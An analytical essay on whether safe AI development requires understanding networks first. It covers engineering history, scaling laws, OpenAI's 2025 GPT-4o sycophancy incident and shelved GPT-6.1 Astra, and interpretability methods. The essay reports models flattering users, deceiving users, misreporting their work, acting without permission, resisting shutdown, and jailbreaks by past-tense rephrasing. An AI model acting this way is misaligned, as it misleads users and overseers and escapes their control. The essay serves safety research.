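Whether failures stay limited depends partly on what people let the system do. London proposes limiting a medical system to tasks it has passed trials for, and a company can require human approval for risky actions. Independent safety devices can help even if nobody understands the main system. Leveson describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose designers removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software to do the same job. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the manufacturer eventually added hardware safety devices. People who think understanding should come first reply that a capable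 AI system, unlike a radiation machine, might find a way around such barriers. MIRI fears that nobody would get the chance to add a missing barrier after a failure.

Steamboats provide evidence for both sides on whether there is time to learn by trial and error. Travel on the western rivers grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, and the risk per mile still fell sharply, so trial and error can keep up with a fast-growing technology. But the estimates that Langlois and colleagues use imply that explosions killed about 18 people a year in 1825–29 and about 70 a year in 1853–60, because travel grew faster than the risk per mile fell. Total harm from AI models could also grow as they become more reliable, if more people use them for more things.

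Leveson calls trial and error a very slow way to gain knowledge. Among other remedies, she recommends keeping systems simple and adding complexity only as fast as experience allows. She praises a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of simple code, which engineers could check in several ways, and criticises a British one with 100,000 lines. AI developers could follow this advice by holding each model back until they had learned enough from the one before. Watt and his partner did something similar when they refused to build high-pressure engines. They also campaigned against these engines, which slowed their adoption in Britain, but other engineers, many with less training, built them anyway.

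## Whether AI developers decide less deliberately for want of understanding

AI developers' knowledge is uneven, like that of early steam engineers, who understood the cylinder much better than the boiler. Developers choose a model's architecture, training settings, data and rewards, then decide whether to release it. They can accurately forecast some effects of these choices before training starts, but they discover others only when testers or customers complain.

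### Gated layers and divine benevolence

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, a three-page paper by Shazeer (2020), is a popular example of guesswork. Besides attention heads, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The standard version multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a second table *W*₂, which gives max(*xW*, 0)*W*₂. A gated layer computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry, so one list controls how much of the other gets through.

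Shazeer trained models with five kinds of gated layer, making the layers narrower so that every model had the same number of weights. The standard model had a final loss of 1.677 on unseen text. All five gated models did better, and the best reached 1.633. Repeated shorter runs of the same design varied by about 0.01 or less, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. A version that only multiplied the two lists got about two-thirds of the largest gain, which suggests that the multiplication matters most. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

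The earlier experiment with gated layers supported predictions even without an explanation for its results. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the transformer. The best gated layer again reduced the loss, from 1.865 to 1.807, while several other changes increased it. A developer who adopted gated layers after that had good reason to expect a lower loss, but less reason to expect improvement on everything else. One gated version had a lower loss than the standard model but scored 21.96 on a question-answering test, where the standard model scored 24.60.

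Six years after Shazeer's paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They used a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one affects the network's output for the other. The table's condition number, κ, is roughly how much faster the network learns the easiest patterns in the data than the hardest. After *t* steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^*t* times its starting value. Guaranteeing that the loss falls to 1% of its starting value takes about 460 steps if κ is 100, and 44 if κ is 10. Lyu and colleagues showed that gating makes κ much smaller in simple two-layer networks.

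They also found that gating hardly changed the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data, including in GPT-2, an early language model. Gating therefore seems to help mainly by speeding up training. The proof covers only simplified networks, but designers can use this kind of explanation, which does not refer to any circuits.

### The 2018 complaints about rigour

Two papers from 2018 argued that the field's habits made it hard to learn even from successful experiments. One was *Winner's Curse?* by Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, including Ali Rahimi, who had called machine learning alchemy the year before. It argued that researchers had come to treat experiments as contests and spent too little effort finding out why a method won. In several areas, older methods had matched or beaten newer ones once researchers tuned both with equal care.

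In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers often failed to identify where an improvement came from. Authors might credit a new architecture when the gain came from better hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised authors who presented speculation as explanation. One example was batch normalisation, a popular technique whose inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Other researchers soon published experiments that cast doubt on this. By Lipton and Steinhardt's standard, Shazeer did better by offering no explanation than he would have by offering an untested one.

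A developer who makes ten changes at once and sees an improvement doesn't know which to keep. That is a serious obstacle to deliberate design, but controlled experiments can remove much of it without anyone looking inside the model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most machine learning research still aims to do well on particular benchmarks, and that researchers rarely say before training what they expect of a model, other than its loss.

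### Predicting a model without knowing its circuits

Developers fit scaling laws to the results of smaller training runs to predict the loss of a larger one. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. With a similar amount of computing, DeepMind could instead train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives about 1.94. The researchers built that model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. DeepMind researchers later spent months looking for the components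 behind a single task in Chinchilla. The researchers who built it had a good reason for choosing its size, even though they didn't know about any of those components.

However, a scaling law is a fitted curve and doesn't explain why loss falls as it does. Hyperparameter transfer comes closer to design based on knowing why something works. The best step size usually changes as a network gets wider, so developers can't just find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to correct for this.

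A neuron adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the step size, η, whatever the network's width. These changes tend to push the neuron's output in the same direction, so one training step shifts it by about *n*η. If a developer widens the layer from 256 inputs to 4,096, the shift becomes 16 times as large, and training may become unstable. Dividing η by 16 for those weights restores the original shift. Yang and colleagues derived a rule like this for each type of layer, then tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training.

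These methods are strong evidence against the claim that design without mechanistic understanding is guesswork. They are weaker evidence about safety because they mostly predict or control loss and the stability of training. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers have also begun to forecast some benchmark scores, how much text a model memorises and how biased it is. But nobody has a formula that predicts from a planned set of rewards how often the finished model will flatter people.

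### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI would have found such a formula useful in the spring of 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI typically tests many small training changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

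A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the flattering answer gets 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, which is less than the candid answer's 0.6. At 50%, the flattering answer gets 0.65, so training favours flattery. The change happens at 40%, and a developer who had tried only smaller weights on feedback might see no sign of it.

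Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who were given it with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the expert testers' impressions and released the model.

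OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and didn't require knowing the cause. In its first public statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

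OpenAI then changed its release rules. Its blocking safety tests had mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a release. Under the new rules, problems with a model's behaviour or personality could also block one, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

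### Whether a look inside would have prevented it

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses this case to argue for better tools. It suggests that with good ways to debug a model's internals, OpenAI might have traced its testers' vague unease to specific changes in behaviour and found the causes before release. Goodfire also recommends "model diffing", which compares a model's internals before and after an update to see what changed, even if nobody knows what to look for.

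This is plausible. The testers noticed a change in tone but didn't identify it as sycophancy. If a comparison had shown stronger activity in features for praise or agreement, they could have known what to test, and their case might have been harder to dismiss. But the tool would have had to distinguish that change from all the harmless ones, and the update was supposed to change the model's personality in some ways.

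The simpler remedy looks sufficient here. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might become sycophantic, so it could have written a test for sycophancy before the release, as it did afterwards. People whose job was to notice such problems had also warned it, and it could have delayed the release while they investigated. A diagnosis would have been more valuable once OpenAI wanted to keep the good parts of the update. Three changes can be switched on or off in eight combinations, but ten changes have 1,024, far too many to train and test one by one. An explanation of how the changes interact would reduce the number of combinations to test. It might come from studying the model's internals, or from an analysis of the rewards like the made-up one above.

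### Five possible causes

How much a diagnosis helps depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a model has a fault with five equally likely causes, each with its own fix. The developer tries the fixes one at a time, in random order, and ships the first that passes a test. The right fix always passes, and a wrong one passes 20% of the time.

The right fix ships only if every wrong fix tried before it fails. If the right fix is tried first, it is certain to ship. If it is tried second, the probability is 0.8, if third, 0.8² = 0.64, and so on. The average over the five positions is (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096)/5 = 0.672, so a wrong fix ships in about 33% of cases.

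Now suppose someone studies the model and puts the true cause first 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the right fix is equally likely to be in any of the four later positions, where its average chance of shipping is (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096)/4 = 0.590. The right fix's overall chance of shipping is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.590 = 0.877, so a wrong fix ships in about 12% of cases.

The developer could improve the test instead. If a wrong fix passes only 5% of the time, the original average becomes (1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574 + 0.8145)/5 = 0.905, so a wrong fix ships in 9.5% of cases without any diagnosis. With the weaker test, the diagnosis would have to be right about 77% of the time to do as well.

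| Chance that a wrong fix passes the test | Wrong fix ships, no diagnosis | Wrong fix ships, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the test can't detect the fault) | 80% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 12% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 3.6% |

Diagnosis prevents the most mistakes when the test can't detect the fault at all, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025. The test is also easiest to improve in that situation, provided someone knows what the fault is.

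The example ignores costs, though either the diagnosis or the stricter test could be much more expensive than the other. It assumes that wrong fixes pass or fail independently, but if a model has learned to recognise the test, they may all pass. It also assumes that the true cause is on the list. If it isn't, all five fixes are wrong, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The stricter test reduces this to 23%, while a diagnosis that only ranks the five listed causes doesn't reduce it. A diagnosis would help if it found a sixth cause, or found two causes acting together, as may have happened with GPT-4o. A diagnosis also needn't come from interpretability. The DeepMind researchers who studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown based their diagnosis on the model's written reasoning.

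### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI had better ways to estimate, before release, how a model would behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, write that most pre-release tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use. Their method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. It correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time in trials with GPT-5 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to the company's other checks.

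Such a replay in April 2025 would probably have produced many flattering replies, though someone would still have had to think of counting them. Because a replay shows only the next reply, it would be less informative about how people's conversations change over weeks with a model that always agrees with them. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had overlooked this change over time.

Replayed chats also can't show much about models that work alone for long periods. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during use by staff, in new ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This was trial and error with a small group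 of users and a way to stop, much like the gradual release that people who favour testing recommend.

In September, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that the model failed to check back for further directions.

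OpenAI's decision about the finished model was deliberate. Jain's reasons were all about behaviour. They justified giving up a launch, and OpenAI didn't need to know which circuits made the model deceptive. The case of GPT-4o was different. In early 2025, OpenAI mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, but in 2026 deception was one of its reasons for stopping a release.

The decisions that produced the model were less deliberate. OpenAI paid for the training and planned a launch before it concluded that the model wasn't safe enough. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful, and a developer might well reward it, but OpenAI lacked a reliable way to predict how much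 unauthorised behaviour would come with it.

On the day the news came out, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The company would like these to become safety cases, the structured arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Testing a finished model can't remove that difficulty, because the argument has to be made before the model exists.

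### Knowledge of training

A designer who wants to prevent deception has to know which training choices lead to it. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers rarely study this. When a model behaves badly, developers usually ask how to train the behaviour away, and less often why it developed. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to some users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Safety training added at the end can also be fragile. Researchers have got around it by putting forbidden questions in the past tense, and have weakened it by training the model further on harmless data.

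Biderman and colleagues describe three abilities that a science of training should give researchers, from easiest to hardest: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, noticing and correcting problems during training, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers already predict loss routinely, but they mostly cannot predict deception, and training a model on a narrow fault can unexpectedly make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

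Interpretability doesn't automatically fill this gap. Most circuit research examines one model at a single point during or at the end of training. It can show which computation produces an answer, but not why the network learned that computation or what would have made it learn another. Someone who identified the circuit behind GPT-4o's flattery would still have to find out that the thumbs-up reward had strengthened it. Researchers have occasionally used knowledge of circuits to propose a change to the architecture, but they still have to train the new network to see whether it uses the change as intended.

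Byrnes raised a similar doubt about Olah's argument. Biderman and colleagues think researchers can connect a model's mechanisms to its training by studying models throughout training and across many runs. Some already do this. One group varied the complexity of sentences in the training data and found that the data determined whether a model learned grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. Another found that researchers can better predict what a model will have memorised by the end of training from partly trained versions of it than from smaller, fully trained models. A developer who saw a model starting to memorise private information could therefore change the data before training ended.

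Biderman and colleagues don't regard successful prediction alone as understanding, since a developer could fit a curve or try enough recipes without learning why any of them work. This may not matter to a company that wants a lower loss next month. It matters more if the next model differs from its predecessors in a way the curve doesn't cover, because without an explanation the developer can't know whether the old pattern should still hold.

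On a very small scale, the modular addition study linked knowledge of how a network works to knowledge of how it trains. Nanda and colleagues used the finished network's algorithm to decide what to measure during training, but they needed separate runs without regularisation to learn what a designer should change.

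## How far trained networks can be understood

The argument that safe design requires understanding networks first doesn't help developers if nobody can understand them well enough. Estimates from October 2026 differ enormously. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that most neurons in one language model have one main job, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Both could be right, because someone can know what each part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts work together.

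### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things comes from an image-recognition network. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a description of it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that the network saved space by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

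In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects a single pattern, and researchers had been naming the objects in the pictures instead of that pattern.

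Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network that Olah's team studied, had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

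Cammarata thinks many neurons in language models seem to have unrelated jobs only because their original jobs expanded during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might miss the connection. In a preliminary audit of the openly available model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

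Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. He may also have had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Other researchers were less impressed. In Newsroom America's summary, Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

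That uncertainty is especially important for safety because a model might plan to deceive someone using thousands of ordinary neurons for people, dates and promises. Labeling each of those neurons correctly would not reveal the plan.

### Tests of the neurons

Potts's criticism was fair when the essay came out, but Goodfire published more systematic measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. For each token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

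AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. To check a description, the researchers had another model use it to predict when the neuron would fire. The model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. In a second test, the researchers switched the neuron off and filled in its strong activations with the other model's predictions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

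Random text is an easy comparison, though, and 95% accuracy can be poor for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the other model's predictions are right 95% of the time, both for passages where the neuron fires and for those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 4,995, so about 98% of its picks would be wrong. The description would be roughly right but much too loose to specify when the neuron fires.

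testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether such descriptions would hold for unfamiliar text, such as jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes a simple minimum standard, that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. Ordinary text is weak evidence about these cases, which are also the ones that behavioural tests are likely to miss.

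The result about weak neurons also looks different when more models are tested. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share needed was 12%, not 7.8%, after inneratom-ai included a group of neurons that Goodfire had always left on.

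Some evidence from outside Goodfire supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in contexts that have little in common, such as text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

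### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If neurons are as legible as Cammarata thinks, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle them. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be hard to read even without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons equally, while the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. To separate the features, a researcher has to look for directions instead of single neurons, which a sparse autoencoder does automatically.

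The autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in the activations *h*, using the formula *z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*), which prevents negative strengths. It then reconstructs the activations as *Dz*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the dictionary *D* to make this loss as small as possible:

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

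The penalty makes the result easier to read but less accurate. Suppose a feature has a true strength of *a*, and its dictionary direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If the dictionary gives the feature a strength of *z*, it adds (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z* to the loss, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is lowest when *z* = *a* − λ/2, or when *z* = 0 if *a* − λ/2 is negative. If λ is 1, a feature with a strength of 3 comes out as 2.5, and one with a strength of 0.4 comes out as 0. Some newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still drop weak ones.

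The autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained, *h* − *Dz*. This remainder may be noise or may contain features that the dictionary lacks. Researchers can test how much it matters by replacing the model's original activations with the reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Nanda agreed that this seemed true but said it was difficult to find the right scaling curve for converting prediction error into computing power.

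The same kind of conversion makes Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss look larger. According to the scaling law for Chinchilla, halving both its weights and its training data would raise its loss by about 3% and cut the computing power for training to a quarter. The comparison is rough because Goodfire used a different model, but it suggests that weak activations contain much of what a model has learned.

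Barez and colleagues discuss other problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some split into several narrower ones. Training the autoencoder again from different random weights can also produce different features, so an autoencoder's features aren't simply a list of the concepts in the network.

Google DeepMind's 2025 tests showed that these problems matter in practice. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They hoped autoencoder features would do well on the unfamiliar prompts by capturing the real concept of harm. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect on both kinds of prompt. Classifiers using a single autoencoder feature did badly even on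 the training data. Those using about 20 features could fit the training data but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders for tasks a probe can do. It is weaker evidence against using them for exploration, because a probe needs labelled examples and can find only what its makers are looking for. The DeepMind researchers still found sparse autoencoders useful for noticing misleading patterns in a dataset.

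### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. Each graph covers one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that was easier to interpret. It had about 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added corrections for the substitute's errors, so that the output matched the original's exactly. When the attention patterns and corrections are held fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a constant. The researchers then graphed the largest of these effects.

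When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". To test this account, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, while another computed the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it wrongly said it had carried the one, as people learn to do at school.

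Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only part of the computation. They take attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. They also don't explain the substitute model's errors. At the time, a person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

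### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Developers could train a network to be easier to understand instead of interpreting it only after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

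They tested the models on 20 simple tasks involving Python code, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit for quotation marks is simple. Early neurons detect a quotation mark and record its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the place where the closing mark belongs.

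Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, made its circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal capability, so no company could replace its best model with a sparse one. The researchers suggest that small sparse models could reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, and they have begun trying to link the internals of sparse models to those of ordinary ones.

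The sparse models are closer than most networks to the readable models Rudin recommends, but they show how much capability developers might have to give up.

### Putting activations into words

Several newer tools, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, describe activations in ordinary sentences, so people don't have to interpret a long list of features. The autoencoders are trained to write descriptions from which a copy of the model can rebuild the activations. This training doesn't directly reward truth, so the descriptions can contain false statements. For example, a description might include the correct statement that the user is asking about a medicine and the false statement that the model is suspicious of the user. If the copy learns to ignore the false statement, it can rebuild the activations just as well.

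Researchers can check a tool's accuracy by testing it on a model whose secret they already know. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about activations, then tested them on models with hidden knowledge, such as a secret word. The word did not appear in the text, so the tool could not read it there. Anthropic has run similar tests on models with planted faults. These tests show that a tool can find the kinds of secrets researchers think of planting, but a goal that develops by itself during training may be harder to find.

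Other benchmarks are too easy. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that methods for describing a model's activations could succeed on datasets from earlier research without access to that model's internals. The descriptions also often reflected information from the model writing them rather than from the model being described. A fair test therefore needs a comparison with a model that sees only the prompt, much as testingthewaters proposes for descriptions of neurons.

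Researchers can also test a description causally. They change one statement in it, rebuild the activations from the edited description, put them into the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This test is harder to pass than reconstruction, but it has to be repeated for each important statement.

### Explanations that AI systems write

AI agents could greatly reduce the human work needed for a full explanation. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. One person spending an hour on each would need more than 600 years of full-time work, but thousands of agents could work at once. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on circuits too. But 1.3 million neurons form nearly 900 billion pairs, and a computation can involve thousands of neurons. Agents could not study every combination, so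 they would need a good way to choose the important ones.

AI agents could also make mistakes faster than people can find them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. Before trusting an agent's account of a trained network, researchers could also check whether the agent gives an equally convincing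 account of a random one.

People could check a random sample of the agents' work. If they examined 300 descriptions of neurons and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the descriptions were wrong. For the largest Gemma 3 model, that could still mean up to about 13,000 wrong descriptions. Checking descriptions of individual neurons also wouldn't show whether the agents had correctly explained how the neurons work together.

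Another AI model could check the rest, but models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. A model with a hidden goal might also write or approve a misleading explanation. It is safer to use checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as testing whether an intervention has the predicted effect, or whether the agents find a fault that people have planted without telling them.

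Some correct explanations may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, according to a book excerpt summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He hopes other tools, perhaps also AI, will break these solutions into manageable pieces.

In the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters, the players learned by solving chess puzzles, without a verbal explanation. They improved, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, but it was hard to judge how completely. Someone who has to approve an AI model needs to understand an explanation well enough to notice if it is wrong, which is a higher standard than improving at puzzles.

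### How much understanding each use requires

Whether Hilton's figure of 0.01% would be alarming depends on the developer's goal. Blocking requests for help with weapons requires far less knowledge of a model than proving that it will never deceive anyone.

| Use | What people need to know | What current methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known type of harmful request | A pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies it | Simple probes often do this well |
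| Changing a particular behaviour | A direction that affects it, and the main side effects | Steering often works, but its side effects are hard to trace |
| Explaining one incident | The main causes in that case | Attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of prompts |
| Finding an unexpected fault | Enough of the network to notice something suspicious | Several tools can find planted faults |
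| Ruling out a dangerous behaviour | Everything in the network that could produce it | No method can do this for a large language model |
| Choosing how to train a model | How training choices lead to mechanisms | Researchers can do this mainly for small networks |

For the first four uses, developers can benefit from a method that misses a lot. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and that the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. One confirmed fault is a good reason to delay a release, even if developers don't understand most of the network.

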